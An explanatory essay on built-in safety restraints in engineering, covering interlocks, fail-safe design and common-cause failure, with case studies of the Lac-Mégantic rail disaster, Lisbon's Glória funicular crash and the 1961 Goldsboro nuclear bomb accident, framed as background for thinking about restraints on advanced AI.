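# Building restraints into machines: where engineering design has succeeded, where it has fallen short, and what this means for advanced AI

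## What a built-in restraint is

A built-in restraint is a feature of a machine or system that stops it doing harm, whatever its operator or its other parts do. The fuse is probably the most familiar example. It is a short piece of wire that melts when the current grows large enough to overheat the wiring in the walls, breaking the circuit without anyone having to notice the overload. A pressure relief valve does a similar job on a boiler. A spring holds the valve shut, but when the steam pushes harder than the spring, the valve opens and lets steam escape before the boiler can burst. Neither part helps to light a room or heat water, and on most days neither is triggered.

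Trains, airliners, reactors and nuclear weapons all carry restraints, many far more elaborate than a fuse. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now build similar restraints into their products, such as filters that block dangerous answers. People disagree about whether the older machines' long record of successes and disasters is any guide to advanced AI, meaning AI systems that match or exceed skilled people at most tasks and act on their own for long periods. Much of the disagreement is about how restraints work and how they fail, as even good ones do. A residual failure is harm, or a near miss, that occurs despite a built-in restraint.

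### Restraints, warnings and the removal of hazards

A built-in restraint works through the design of the machine, whereas signs, training courses and rules in the operator's handbook work only if a person reads, remembers and obeys them. The punch press, which stamps shapes out of metal and can crush a hand, shows the difference. American factories put up signs telling workers to keep their hands out and had workers signal to one another, but workers still lost thousands of fingers and hands, according to *Can't Rather than Don't* (2014), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. The Ford Motor Company then designed presses that would operate only when each worker pressed two buttons, one with each hand, which kept their hands out of the press. The article calls the accident "impossible" after this change. That is too strong, because the protection works only while the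 buttons work and nobody wedges one of them down, but the new design no longer relied on every worker paying attention at every stroke.

The US military has made the same preference an official ranking. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for the design of military equipment, ranks ways of dealing with a hazard from most to least effective. Designers should remove the hazard if they can. If they can't, they should change the design to make an accident less likely or less severe, then add engineered features that interrupt an accident as it develops, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective clothing. The last level on the standard's probability scale is reserved for hazards that no longer exist, so training and warnings can never bring a hazard to that level. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023),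 sets a similar order of duties for manufacturers, with information for the user last. The ranking is a rule of thumb, and a well-trained crew may do better than a badly made guard.

Restraints are in the middle of the military ranking. Inherent safety is at the top, and it means removing a hazard from the design instead of adding a restraint to control it. AIChE gives the example of a village built on high ground rather than behind dikes.

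The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz gave the idea its modern form. In 1974, a cloud of flammable vapour leaked from a chemical plant at Flixborough, in England, and exploded. Plants of that type held large stocks of hot liquid under pressure because most of the raw material passed through without reacting and had to be sent through again. Engineers usually accepted such stocks and added protective equipment. In a 1977 lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak" (AIChE, 2012), Kletz asked whether plants needed the stocks at all.

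Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, used fire protection to show where inherent safety begins. A water spray is an active measure because someone or something has to turn it on, and even then the valves may not open. Fire insulation is passive and needs no starting, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and not put it back. Both are restraints. A material that does not burn needs neither, because there is no fire to restrain. Kletz also gives an example from waterworks. Operators who control the acidity of drinking water with sulphuric acid can add too much, but they cannot overdose the water with carbon dioxide, because the excess does not dissolve.

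The approach has limits, which its advocates acknowledge. A change that reduces one hazard can introduce another. For example, ultraviolet light can cure coatings without flammable solvents, but the light is itself dangerous in the wrong place. A more basic limit is that the property that makes something hazardous may also make it useful. Petrol is the standard example, and AIChE concludes that control is what matters in such cases. Designers can still keep the quantities small, but they need restraints for the hazard that remains.

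### A safe state to fall into

Most restraints work by putting the machine into a safe state, a condition in which it can do no harm, such as a circuit without current or a train at rest. A design is fail-safe if a fault or a loss of power puts the machine into that state. The machine needs power to stay out of the safe state but none to enter it. Many offices and hotels have fire doors of this kind. An electromagnet holds the door open against a spring. When the alarm sounds, the current stops and the spring shuts the door. A power cut or a broken wire has the same effect.

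A fail-safe design covers only the faults its makers anticipated. A relief valve that has rusted shut, for example, will stay shut however high the pressure climbs. The safe state is also not always obvious. When the power fails, the lock on an exit should release so that people can escape a fire, while the lock on a strongroom should hold. A designer worried about both fire and theft at the same door must decide which harm is worse.

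Some machines cannot reach a safe state quickly. If a pilot switches off an aircraft's engines in flight, it becomes a glider with few places to land. It can do no harm only once it is parked on the ground, and getting there may take an hour of skilled flying. Stopping can even be the dangerous choice. A pilot landing on an aircraft carrier opens the throttle to full power at touchdown because the aircraft needs enough speed to take off again if the wires on the deck fail to catch it.

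When stopping isn't a safe option, designers use redundancy, which means having more than one part that can do the same job in case one fails. A car's brakes have two separate hydraulic circuits for this reason. Aircraft systems often have three identical units, with logic that compares their outputs. If one unit's output differs from the other two, the system ignores that unit and keeps running. If a second unit then fails, the logic can detect that the remaining outputs differ but may not be able to identify the correct one, so the system disconnects itself. Redundancy is much more demanding than a fail-safe design such as a fuse, which only has to break the circuit, because a redundant system has to keep producing correct outputs while part of it is broken.

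### Interlocks, layers and overrides

An interlock is a device that makes a dangerous action impossible until a stated condition is met. A microwave oven has one in its door. Microwaves heat flesh as easily as food, so a switch in the latch cuts the power when the door is open.

The rule on *Microwave ovens* in the US Code of Federal Regulations requires each oven to have at least two working interlocks, and the failure of any single component must not disable them all. At least one must be out of reach of fingers and of a straight object 10 centimetres long, so that nobody can easily make it register a closed door when the door is open. Ordinary servicing must not disable the interlocks either. The oven must also have a monitor that shuts it down if an interlock fails and keeps it off until someone repairs it. The monitor is commonly another switch, which short-circuits the supply and blows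 the fuse if the door opens while an interlock is stuck.

The same rule requires warning labels, for instance against running the oven with an object caught in the door. A manufacturer can apply for an exemption from such a label, which depends on whether the oven is expected to stay within the radiation limits even when a user does what the label forbids. The labels are therefore meant for cases where the built-in restraint may not be enough.

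Two interlocks doing the same job provide redundancy, whereas defence in depth places several restraints in succession, each meant to catch what the one before it missed. A domestic water heater has a thermostat to control the temperature. If the thermostat sticks, a separate cut-out breaks the circuit, and if the cut-out fails as well, a relief valve lets the hot water out before the tank bursts. The cut-out and the valve work by different means, which is an advantage. In *Making Facilities Safer by Design*, Ellis observes that accidents in the process industries normally involve the failure of several protective barriers, and therefore argues for removing hazards instead of relying on "bolt-on" protection. This is weaker evidence against barriers than it sounds, because a plant with several barriers can have an accident only if they all fail, and the many faults that the first barrier stopped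 never enter the accident statistics.

An override is a way for a person to set a restraint aside. Doctors in the United States, alarmed by the number of children with burns from microwave ovens, proposed a child-resistant door that takes two distinct operations to open. UL Standards & Engagement says the requirement also covers an override for opening the door in a single action. Designers provide overrides because they cannot foresee every situation in which a restraint will be a nuisance or a danger. But an override makes safety depend once more on somebody's judgement, which the restraint was meant to avoid. Tampering has the same effect without the designer's consent. OSHA (2002), the US agency for workplace safety, listed it among the hazards of microwave devices in hospital laboratories, because radiation may leak when someone has defeated the interlocks.

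### When layers fail together

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the microwave rule, describes two "independent" interlock systems in its guide *Microwave Ovens*, but a single fault can bypass both. The FDA's *Incident of Open Door Microwave Oven Operation Caused by a Loose Connector*, a letter to manufacturers, concerns an oven that exposed someone to excessive microwaves. A connector had slipped off its terminal, touched the one beside it and become welded there. That second terminal drew its power from a point ahead of the interlocks, so current bypassed all of them and the oven could run with its door open. The manufacturer examined more than 2,500 unsold ovens, and the FDA concluded that the case was isolated. Wiring errors could also have this effect. The FDA's *Open Door Operation of Microwave Ovens as a Result of Oven Miswiring* (1980) followed three incidents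 in which miswired ovens had run with the door open.

In a third case, corrosion did the same thing more slowly. A laboratory worker was using a household oven to heat corrosive chemicals, and the vapours reached the switches. Investigators found a broken spring in the first interlock, a detached contact in the second and a brittle spring in the monitor. Both interlocks were passing current permanently and the monitor could no longer pass any, so the oven ran with the door open and exposed the worker to high levels of radiation. In response, the FDA encouraged makers of household ovens to warn users against heating corrosive chemicals, and asked makers of laboratory equipment to shield the electronics and vent the fumes. Letters of this kind cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because they do not count the ovens that worked, but they do show that one cause can disable every layer of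 a design.

This is a common-cause failure: one cause that disables several restraints at once. A small calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose a machine has three layers of protection, each of which fails 1 time in 100 when the machine needs it. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or 1 time in a million. Now suppose that one in ten of each layer's failures comes from a shared cause that disables all three. The shared cause then strikes with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The other nine tenths of the failures are still independent, and the chance that they coincide is 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.0000007. The total is about 0.001, or 1 time in 1,000. The layers are as good individually as they were before, and the machine is a thousand times less safe than the first sum suggested.

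Adding more layers hardly helps. On the same assumptions, two layers would fail together about 1.08 times in 1,000 and three layers about 1.00 times, and a fourth would make almost no difference. Making the shared cause rarer does help, but even if only one failure in 10,000 were shared, the shared cause would still contribute as much to the total as coincidence does.

Engineers call the shared fraction beta, and the calculation is a version of their beta-factor model. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a software maker's help page, presents it as the most basic model of its type because it assumes that the shared cause always disables every component. Real causes sometimes leave a component working, so this assumption makes the model too pessimistic. The one in ten above is only an illustration, and real values of beta often have little more evidence behind them. Under IEC 61508, an international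 standard for electronic safety systems, engineers estimate beta by scoring a checklist about design and operation. The result is an informed guess, which limits the accuracy of the whole estimate.

The evidence that shared causes matter in practice comes largely from nuclear power. In *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure in the Significance Determination*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concludes from operating experience that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the time safety systems are unavailable. The components may share a design, a manufacturer, a maintenance routine or an environment. Analysts find these shared causes hard to spot because none of them is a property of any one component. After one part fails, people often test its duplicates and, if those work, argue that the failure was a one-off. The NRC does not lower its risk estimate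 on that basis. That seems right, even apart from the general limits on what testing can prove about reliability, because a careless maintenance routine that has ruined one pump may not have damaged the next one yet.

The remedy is to make the layers different, or at least to keep them apart. After the miswiring incidents, the FDA recommended putting one interlock on each side of the electrical supply, so that a single stray connection would be less likely to bypass both.

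Judging a restraint, whether it is a train brake or a filter on an AI system, therefore requires asking exactly what it does and whether there is a safe state for it to reach. It also requires asking what the restraint depends on, which may be a power supply, a sensor, a clean electrical contact or a person who leaves it switched on. Its past performance should ideally be given as a rate, since a list of accidents leaves out the occasions on which the restraint worked. The last question is what it failed to stop, as with the microwave oven, whose designers had allowed for the failure of any single component but not for vapour reaching three.

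## Train and cable-car brakes that apply themselves

An ordinary brake works only if somebody applies it and every part between the handle and the wheel is sound. In the second half of the nineteenth century, inventors designed brakes, first for lifts and then for trains, that were held off by the pull of a rope or the pressure of air, so that a snapped rope or a burst hose would apply them. A fire door held open by an electromagnet works on the same principle, but a brake must also grip a heavy load for as long as necessary. At Lac-Mégantic, in Quebec, 47 people died in 2013 after a train's automatic brake failed to come on. In 2025, a funicular's brakes came on but could not hold the car, and 16 people died in Lisbon.

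### Otis's safety catch

Early factory hoists hung from a rope, and if the rope broke, the platform fell. Elisha Otis, an American mechanic, devised a catch for them in the early 1850s. He mounted a bowed steel spring, like those under wagons, on top of the platform and tied the hoisting rope to it. A guide rail on each side of the shaft had ratchet teeth. While the rope held, the platform's weight kept the spring bent. When the rope broke, the spring straightened and pushed a catch into the teeth on either side. In 1854, Otis stood on a raised platform at an exhibition in New York while an assistant cut the rope, and the platform dropped only a few inches.

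The catch works without power or human attention, but it needs a sound spring and sound rails, and it responds only to a slack rope. If the winding machinery fails and lets the rope run out, the rope may stay tight enough to keep the spring bent while the platform comes down much too fast. Later lifts therefore have a speed governor, which clamps the car to its rails when it descends too quickly, whatever the reason. The governor has its own rope, which can also break. In 1945, a bomber hit the Empire State Building and severed both the hoisting ropes and the governor rope of one lift. This common-cause failure let the car fall more than 70 storeys, though the operator survived.

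Nobody kept national counts of hoist deaths in the 1850s, so the number of lives the catch has saved is unknown. Even good figures would be hard to interpret, because the catch changed who used lifts. A New York shop installed a passenger lift in 1857, and tall buildings followed. Comparing deaths before and after the catch would mean comparing a few factory workers with the population of a modern city.

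### Westinghouse's automatic air brake

On early American trains, brakemen ran along the roofs of the cars and turned a hand wheel on each one to apply its brakes. George Westinghouse's first air brake, of 1869, let the driver brake all the cars from the locomotive. A pump compressed air, and the driver released it into a pipe that ran the length of the train. The air filled a cylinder under each car and pushed the brake shoes against the wheels. But if a hose burst or the train came apart, the air escaped and the brakes didn't work.

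Westinghouse's automatic brake of 1872 reversed the role of the pipe. Modern trains still use this arrangement. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, on the Lac-Mégantic accident, explains it using present-day pressures. While the train is running, the locomotive keeps the train pipe at about 90 pounds per square inch (psi). Air from the pipe also fills a reservoir on each car. Each car's brake cylinder is empty, and the brake shoes are clear of the wheels.

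To brake, the driver lets air out of the pipe. Each car has a valve that responds to the difference between the pressure in the pipe and the pressure in the car's own reservoir. In Westinghouse's design, a small piston has pipe air on one side and reservoir air on the other. When the pipe pressure drops, the reservoir air pushes the piston across, which opens a passage from the reservoir to the brake cylinder. The car then brakes with air it already carries. To release the brakes, the driver restores the pressure in the pipe. The piston moves back, the cylinder empties and the reservoir refills.

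A burst hose applies the brakes the same way the driver does, by letting air out of the pipe, only faster. If a coupling breaks and the train divides, both halves stop. Each car stores enough energy to brake itself, so the locomotive's pump has to work beforehand but not at the moment of failure.

The valve cannot respond to every fall in pressure, however, because long trains have many joints that all leak a little, and a valve that reacted to the slightest loss would keep stopping the train needlessly. In Westinghouse's valve, the reservoir fills through a narrow groove beside the piston. If the pipe pressure falls slowly, air seeps back through the groove, the pressures on the two sides of the piston stay nearly equal, and the piston doesn't move. A slow enough leak therefore will not apply the brake.

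An accident near Armagh, in Ireland, in June 1889 showed why the automatic feature mattered. An excursion train stalled on a hill, and the crew uncoupled the rear carriages so that the engine could take the front ones ahead. The train's continuous vacuum brake was not automatic, so the rear carriages lost it when they were uncoupled. A hand brake failed to hold them, and they ran back down the hill into the following train. About 80 people died. Parliament made automatic brakes compulsory on passenger trains that summer. The same law provided for signalling that kept trains a safe distance apart and for interlocks between points and signals, so nobody can credit the later fall in passenger deaths to the brakes alone.

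The American record has a similar problem. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required railways to fit enough power brakes for the driver to control a train without brakemen on the roofs. It also required automatic couplers, because workers had been standing between moving cars to join them by hand. Congress set a deadline of 1898, which regulators extended to 1900. Federal counts show that deaths among workers coupling cars fell from more than 400 in 1893 to fewer than 200 in 1902, and injuries from about 11,000 to under 3,000. This drop is the clearest success of the Act, but it came from the couplers rather than the brakes.

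The effect of the brakes is harder to measure. Deaths among railway workers from all causes rose from about 2,700 in 1893 to about 4,500 in 1907, while the workforce nearly doubled, so the risk per worker fell only modestly, from about 3.1 to 2.7 deaths a year per thousand. Better brakes had made it practical to run heavier and faster trains, and the added weight and speed probably offset part of the gain in safety. Railways had also improved their signals and rolling stock. An automatic brake is almost certainly safer than a hand brake on the same train, but these statistics don't show how many lives it saved.

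### Lac-Mégantic: a leak too slow to trigger the brake

The train that destroyed the centre of Lac-Mégantic carried 7.7 million litres of crude oil in 72 tank cars. It belonged to the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway and had a single driver operating it. At about 10.50 p.m. on 5 July 2013, he parked it for the night on the main line at Nantes, seven miles uphill from the town, on a slope of just under 1 per cent. Because of the slope, the parked train was safe only while something held it in place.

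Three kinds of brake could have done so. The automatic brake acts on every car. The locomotives also have an independent air brake, which works much like Westinghouse's 1869 design. The driver puts air directly into the cylinders, and the brake holds only while the air stays there. Each car and locomotive also has a hand brake, which somebody tightens by turning a wheel and which needs no air.

The driver stopped the train with the automatic brake and set the independent brake. He then applied seven hand brakes, on the five locomotives and two other cars, and shut down every engine except the one in front. The railway's rules required the hand brakes to be able to hold the train on their own, and required the driver to test this. He released the automatic brake for the test but left the independent brake on. The train did not move, and he concluded that it was secure.

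The front engine was smoking because of a makeshift repair months earlier, and it caught fire soon after the driver left for his hotel. Firefighters put the fire out by cutting off the fuel, which stopped the engine at 11.58 p.m. They also switched off the electrical breakers in the cab. Both actions followed the railway's instructions. But with no engine running, the compressor no longer replaced the air leaking out of the brakes. From about 12.06 a.m. the pressure in the train pipe fell by roughly 1 psi a minute, and eight minutes later the pressure in the locomotives' brake cylinders began to fall at the same rate.

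Investigators later measured the forces that the brakes had exerted. The figures are in pounds:

| | Independent brake | Hand brakes | Total | Needed to hold the train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the air leaked away | 215,500 | 48,600 | 264,100 | 146,700 |
| When the train began to roll, at 12.58 a.m. | 97,400 | 48,600 | 146,000 | 146,700 |

The hand brakes had been supplying only a third of the necessary force. As the air leaked out, the total braking force fell to half of one per cent below what was needed, and the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles an hour, and 63 tank cars derailed near the centre of the town. They spilled about 6 million litres of oil, which caught fire and exploded.

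The automatic brake should have compensated for the lost air, since a drop in air pressure is what applies it. But the Transportation Safety Board of Canada explains that the valves needed pressure to fall by about 3 psi a minute, and the leak was only a third as fast. When investigators drained 80 of the 90 psi from a single car's pipe over 75 minutes, its brakes never engaged. Had the leak been fast enough to apply the brakes automatically, they would probably have held the train until morning and prevented the accident. The leak was somewhat fast by industry standards but still within the normal range, and the brakes could stay off even if every valve on the cars was working properly.

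The air was also of little use by the time the train moved, because the pressure in the pipe had dropped to about 30 psi. Below 40 psi, even a sudden release of air cannot be relied on to produce an emergency stop. A brake that responds to the loss of its own supply therefore works only if it has enough of that supply beforehand.

The hand brakes had no such weakness, but their strength depended on how many were applied and how hard the driver had turned each wheel. The company's table gave a minimum of nine for a train of this length, which would not have held it either. The full report puts the number needed without the air brakes at 18 to 26, while the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* gives 17 to 26. One of the seven hand brakes the driver applied contributed nothing, because a worn valve on the second locomotive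 had kept air in the cylinder and stopped the brake from gripping. When investigators timed the job on a similar train, applying 18 hand brakes took eight minutes longer than applying 7.

The driver had made about 60 eastbound trips on this service in the previous year, and he and others had parked trains at Nantes in much the same way without a runaway. Each time, they had left an engine running. The lack of runaways was therefore evidence that the hand brakes and a running compressor together could hold a train, but people on the railway had taken it as evidence about the hand brakes alone. A proper test of the hand brakes would have corrected the mistake, but the company's checks on its drivers never covered how they did that test.

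Two further restraints might have saved the train. One was a device that applies the brakes if the driver stops responding to its alarms. It is usually fail-safe, meaning that it also applies the brakes when its power is cut. On the front locomotive, however, it was wired directly to the battery, so it still had power after the firefighters opened the breakers. The investigators tested eight of the company's locomotives and found that five did not brake when the breakers were opened. No regulation required them to, so no inspector had to check. The other restraint was an automatic starter on two of the locomotives, which would have restarted the engine when brake pressure fell. The driver had disabled it, apparently without knowing, by shutting those engines down by hand.

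After the accident, the Canadian government banned one-person crews on trains with dangerous goods, although the investigators could not conclude that a second person would have prevented the runaway. In August 2014, the Transportation Safety Board also recommended that railways add physical defences. These can be as simple as a wheel chock, which can weigh 20 pounds, or a portable derail, which can weigh about 40 and forces a runaway off the track before it gains speed. The main line where the train was parked had no derail, although the siding beside it had one locked in place to protect the main line.

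### The Glória funicular: brakes too weak without the cable

Lisbon's Glória funicular had two cars on a steep street, joined by a cable that ran under the road and round a large wheel at the top. The weight of the descending car helped pull the other up. Portugal's air and rail accident investigation office, GPIAAF, described the system in its *Nota Informativa Abertura de Investigação* (2025), three days after the accident. Each car weighed about 14 tonnes empty and could carry 42 passengers and a driver. Electric motors in the cars had to overcome only friction and the difference between the two loads.

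The main brake used compressed air to press eight shoes on each car against the steel edges of the cable slot, and a separate hand brake acted on the wheels. The designers had designed the main brake to apply at full force in two ways if the cable failed. A mechanism where the cable attached to the car triggered the brake when the cable stopped pulling. A second device, at the wheel at the top of the hill, cut the electricity to both cars when it no longer detected the load, which also applied the brake.

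At about 6.03 p.m. on 3 September 2025, the cable came away from the upper car after the cars had moved only about six metres. The lower car ran back about ten metres and stopped. The upper car ran downhill, and its driver immediately applied both the air brake and the hand brake, but neither slowed it. After about 170 metres it derailed on a curve and struck a building at roughly 60 kilometres an hour. The accident took less than 50 seconds.

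GPIAAF found that the device at the top of the hill had cut the power as intended. It had not yet established whether the mechanism on the car had worked, but the driver had applied the brakes in any case. According to GPIAAF's note, the brakes were not powerful enough to stop a moving car unless the other car's weight balanced it through the cable. Majumdar (2025), in *Lisbon funicular crash cable was substandard*, writes that the power cut stopped the air brake from working, which contradicts GPIAAF's description of the design. The brakes could not replace the cable on either account, but tests have yet to establish what the air brake did on the day.

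A rough calculation shows how much the brakes depended on the cable. The street rises 18 metres for every 100 on average, so gravity pulls a car downhill with a force of a little under 18 per cent of its weight. For a full car of about 17 tonnes, that is a pull of 3 tonnes. With the cable intact, the other car's weight offsets most of this pull. Even if one car is full and the other empty, the difference is only about half a tonne, and the brakes on both cars can share it. Without the cable, the upper car's brakes must hold about six times as much on their own. Stopping a car that is already moving takes still more force, which this calculation leaves out.

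The brakes therefore depended on the cable, the part whose failure they were meant to guard against. Otis's catch did not depend on a cable in this way, because its teeth carried the platform's whole weight. The Glória's designers had provided two ways to apply the brake, but no second brake could stop the car once the first proved too weak.

It is not yet known why the cable failed. GPIAAF's preliminary report of October 2025 found that the type of cable in use since 2022 was not certified for carrying people and did not suit this kind of funicular (RTP, *Relatório aponta falhas da Carris na aquisição e manutenção do cabo*, 2025). Carris, the city's transport company, had sent suppliers the specification for a different lift and failed to notice (ECO News, *Lisbon funicular cable uncertified, did not comply with specs says report*, 2025). However, identical cables had run without incident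 for 601 days on the Glória and 606 on the Lavra, another of the city's funiculars, whereas this one broke after 337. GPIAAF said it could not yet tell whether the cable's unsuitability mattered, and that other factors must have played a part.

Simple overload also looks unlikely, because a new cable of this type breaks at about 68 tonnes, more than twenty times the pull of a full car. According to the preliminary report, quoted in O Cidadão's *Cabo do elevador da Glória não respeitava especificações nem estava certificado*, the strands had broken progressively over time and in several different ways. Laboratory work was planned to establish how they broke.

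If the damage built up gradually, an inspection might have caught it. Maintenance workers had inspected the funicular that morning and found nothing wrong with the cable or the brakes. But the cable broke inside its attachment to the upper car, where nobody could see it without taking the fitting apart. GPIAAF reported in its September note that the maintenance programme was up to date, but a daily inspection could be done properly and still miss damage there. The national transport regulator was not supervising the funicular, and the investigators could not at first identify any public body with a duty to do so.

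GPIAAF issued six formal recommendations in November 2025, four to Carris and two to the regulator. RTP's *GPIAAF formalizou recomendações de segurança aceites por Carris e IMT* (2026) reports that both accepted them. Carris was to review how it buys, accepts and installs safety-critical components, and to reassess the risks of running and maintaining its trams and funiculars. The preliminary report had also linked reopening the other funiculars to proof that their brakes could stop a car after a cable break, which the Glória's brakes had failed to do.

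Further evidence about the cable became public in November 2026. CATIM, a technical centre for the metalworking industry, had inspected the city's lifts in October and November 2025. RTP's *Elevador da Glória. Relatórios de auditoria externa confirmam desconformidades nos cabos* (2026) reports that four of them had cables that were not certified for carrying people. The certificate for the Glória's cable forbade using it with a swivel, but the attachments to the cars had swivels. CATIM also found no evidence of a magnetic inspection, which can reveal broken wires inside a steel rope, after the last cable was installed in 2024. These findings concern the cable and the fitting where it failed, but they do not establish what broke it.

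The other lifts differed greatly in how much they depended on a single cable. CATIM concluded that the Lavra, which had carried passengers until the day of the accident, was not safe to operate. An engineering institute had raised doubts about its cable in February 2023. The Santa Justa, a vertical lift, also had cables of the wrong type. But it hangs from twelve of them, and CATIM considered it safe because the system was "more than redundant", according to The Portugal Brief's *Audits Signed a Year Ago Found Lisbon's Glória, Lavra, Bica* (2026). Opposition councillors received the reports only on 18 November 2026 and accused the city's leadership of hiding them.

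One funicular, the Graça, has reopened. CATIM found it compliant overall, with shortcomings in its evacuation plan. Executive Digest's *Carris abriu Funicular da Graça 50 dias antes de concluir auditoria* (2026) reports that Carris put it into service on 30 April 2026, 50 days before completing an internal audit of its maintenance plan, and that safety recommendations remain unmet.

According to Executive Digest's *Acidente/Elevador* (2026), GPIAAF now expects to publish its final report by the end of March 2027, after the technical tests proved more complex than planned. The agency shares those tests with the public prosecutors because some of them destroy the evidence, so nobody can repeat them. The items under examination include the cable, its attachment, the electrical system and the grip of the brake shoes on the steel slot, according to Ministério Público's *Descarrilamento do elevador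 da Glória. Ponto de situação do inquérito*.

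## Keeping nuclear weapons from going off by accident

A train brake that comes on needlessly delays the train by a few minutes, but a safety switch that wrongly blocks a nuclear weapon produces a dud in wartime. Armed forces want a weapon that explodes every time the president orders it and never at any other time. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* calls this the "Always/Never" problem. Each switch that blocks an accidental explosion can also stick during an authorised attack. In the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia, the US laboratory responsible for the arming and safety systems of nuclear weapons, proposed an extra switch for missile warheads, and the Army objected that it would make them less reliable. Air Force officers objected for a different reason. William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official, recalled in a history published by the National Security Archive (2022)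 that Sandia's staff had called such switches "goofproofers", and that the officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

A restraint can satisfy both demands only if it responds to something that an order always produces and an accident never does.

### Cores stored outside the bomb

Most nuclear bombs contain a core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium inside a shell of ordinary explosive. When the shell goes off evenly on all sides, it squeezes the core until a chain reaction begins. In the early American bombs, crews kept the core in a separate container and inserted it shortly before use, often in the bomb bay on the way to the target. Without its core, a bomb could burn or blow up in a crash but could not produce a nuclear explosion. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) calls these weapons inherently safe until assembly. When a bomber carrying a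 nuclear bomb crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, there was no danger of a nuclear explosion because the core was separate from the bomb, according to *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998).

This protection had weakened even before designers gave it up. From 1952, some bombs had a motor-driven screw that pushed the core into place. Donnell points out in his slides that an accident could assemble the weapon by running the motor or crushing the parts together.

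From 1957, factories built the core permanently into the weapon. These sealed weapons needed less fissile material and less maintenance. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, explains that they also exposed workers to less radiation and suited missiles, because nobody can insert a core into a warhead in flight. But the decisive reason for the change was probably speed, since planners feared a surprise attack that would leave no time to assemble weapons.

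A sealed weapon always contains everything it needs for a nuclear explosion, so safety now depended on switches that kept electricity away from the detonators. In 1958, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor", and a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). A 1959 Sandia study, however, described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" as long as the military wanted its weapons ready for use.

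### Goldsboro, 1961

In the 1960s, the US Air Force kept B-52 bombers in the air with nuclear weapons aboard, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. On 24 January 1961, one of these bombers was flying off the east coast when its right wing began leaking fuel. The leak became a rupture, and the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in two minutes. The pilot lost control while preparing to land, and the aircraft broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Five of the eight crew survived. The two hydrogen bombs aboard fell out. Each had a yield of about 4 megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

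In a deliberate attack, the crew would have set each bomb's arm/safe switch to "arm" from the cockpit and pulled out its safety pins with cords that ran to their compartment. As the bomb left the aircraft, rods would have slid out and started a small generator. The fall would then have triggered most of the remaining steps: a parachute would open, pressure switches would respond to the altitude, a timer would run, and batteries would activate. On impact, a final switch would have sent the signal to fire.

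At Goldsboro, the crew had left everything at "safe". But when the fuselage twisted apart, it pulled the cords, and the cords pulled the pins. Sandia sent an investigator, H. D. Bickelman, to examine what was left. His findings, in Bickelman's *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961), differ for the two bombs:

| | Bomb whose parachute opened | Bomb that fell freely |
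|---|---|---|
| Arming rods | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| Timer | Ran to the end | Stopped by the impact after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Arm/safe switch | At "safe" | Indicator at "arm", but contacts never closed |

The bomb with the parachute landed almost intact, its nose 18 inches into the soil. It had gone through the whole normal sequence except for the arm/safe switch, which blocked the firing signal.

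The free-falling bomb was further from exploding, because it hit the ground before its timer had finished. The impact nevertheless turned the indicator on its arm/safe switch to "arm". Only a closer examination showed that the switch had broken internally without closing its contacts. People at the site first assumed from the crater that the bomb's ordinary explosive had gone off, but Bickelman rejected this after recovering the parts. A 1987 Sandia review, quoted in Wellerstein's *The final switch* (2013), says that the explosive did detonate, but Bickelman's report is probably better evidence because he had examined the wreckage. Part of the bomb, containing uranium, is still in the ground, and the Air Force bought the right to stop anyone digging there without permission.

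Bickelman concluded that Sandia's components had worked as expected in a bomb that left the aircraft with its switch set to "safe". A second Sandia analysis that February also found that the switch had worked, but recommended that the Air Force speed up a modification, already under way, to remove the cords.

Eight years later, Parker Jones, who supervised Sandia's nuclear weapons safety department, judged the same events very differently in a memo. Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013) reports that the memo became public in 2013, when the writer Eric Schlosser gave it to *The Guardian*. Jones counted four safety mechanisms in the bomb with the parachute. The break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of them, leaving only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch".

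The two judgements are compatible, because Bickelman was describing whether the switch had worked and Jones was asking whether anyone should have relied on it. The record of similar switches supports Jones. A small motor moved the switch when it received 28 volts from the aircraft, and an aircraft that is breaking up has many loose wires at that voltage. Weaver writes that Jones knew of several weapons that had flown with the switch enabled because of short circuits or human error. Donnell's slides list 25 switches of this type that operated by accident between 1961 and 1981, and an internal Sandia film gives the number as about 30. These counts don't give a failure rate, and they provide little direct evidence about crashes, where accidental operation was presumably more likely.

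Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told officials in 1963 that "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion.

The bomb's defence in depth was weaker than it seemed, because a single accident could satisfy most of its interlocks. The rods, pressure switches and timer each responded to some part of a fall from an aircraft, and an accidental fall has the same parts as a deliberate one. Only the arm/safe switch required something that a falling bomb would not normally supply, and that was a very ordinary electrical signal.

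### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Further accidents exposed weapons to conditions that designers had not considered. In December 1964, a bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire, so the weapons went from extreme cold to intense heat. Wolfgang sees this as an argument for a general method of safety, because nobody can list every combination of cold, fire, crushing and stray current.

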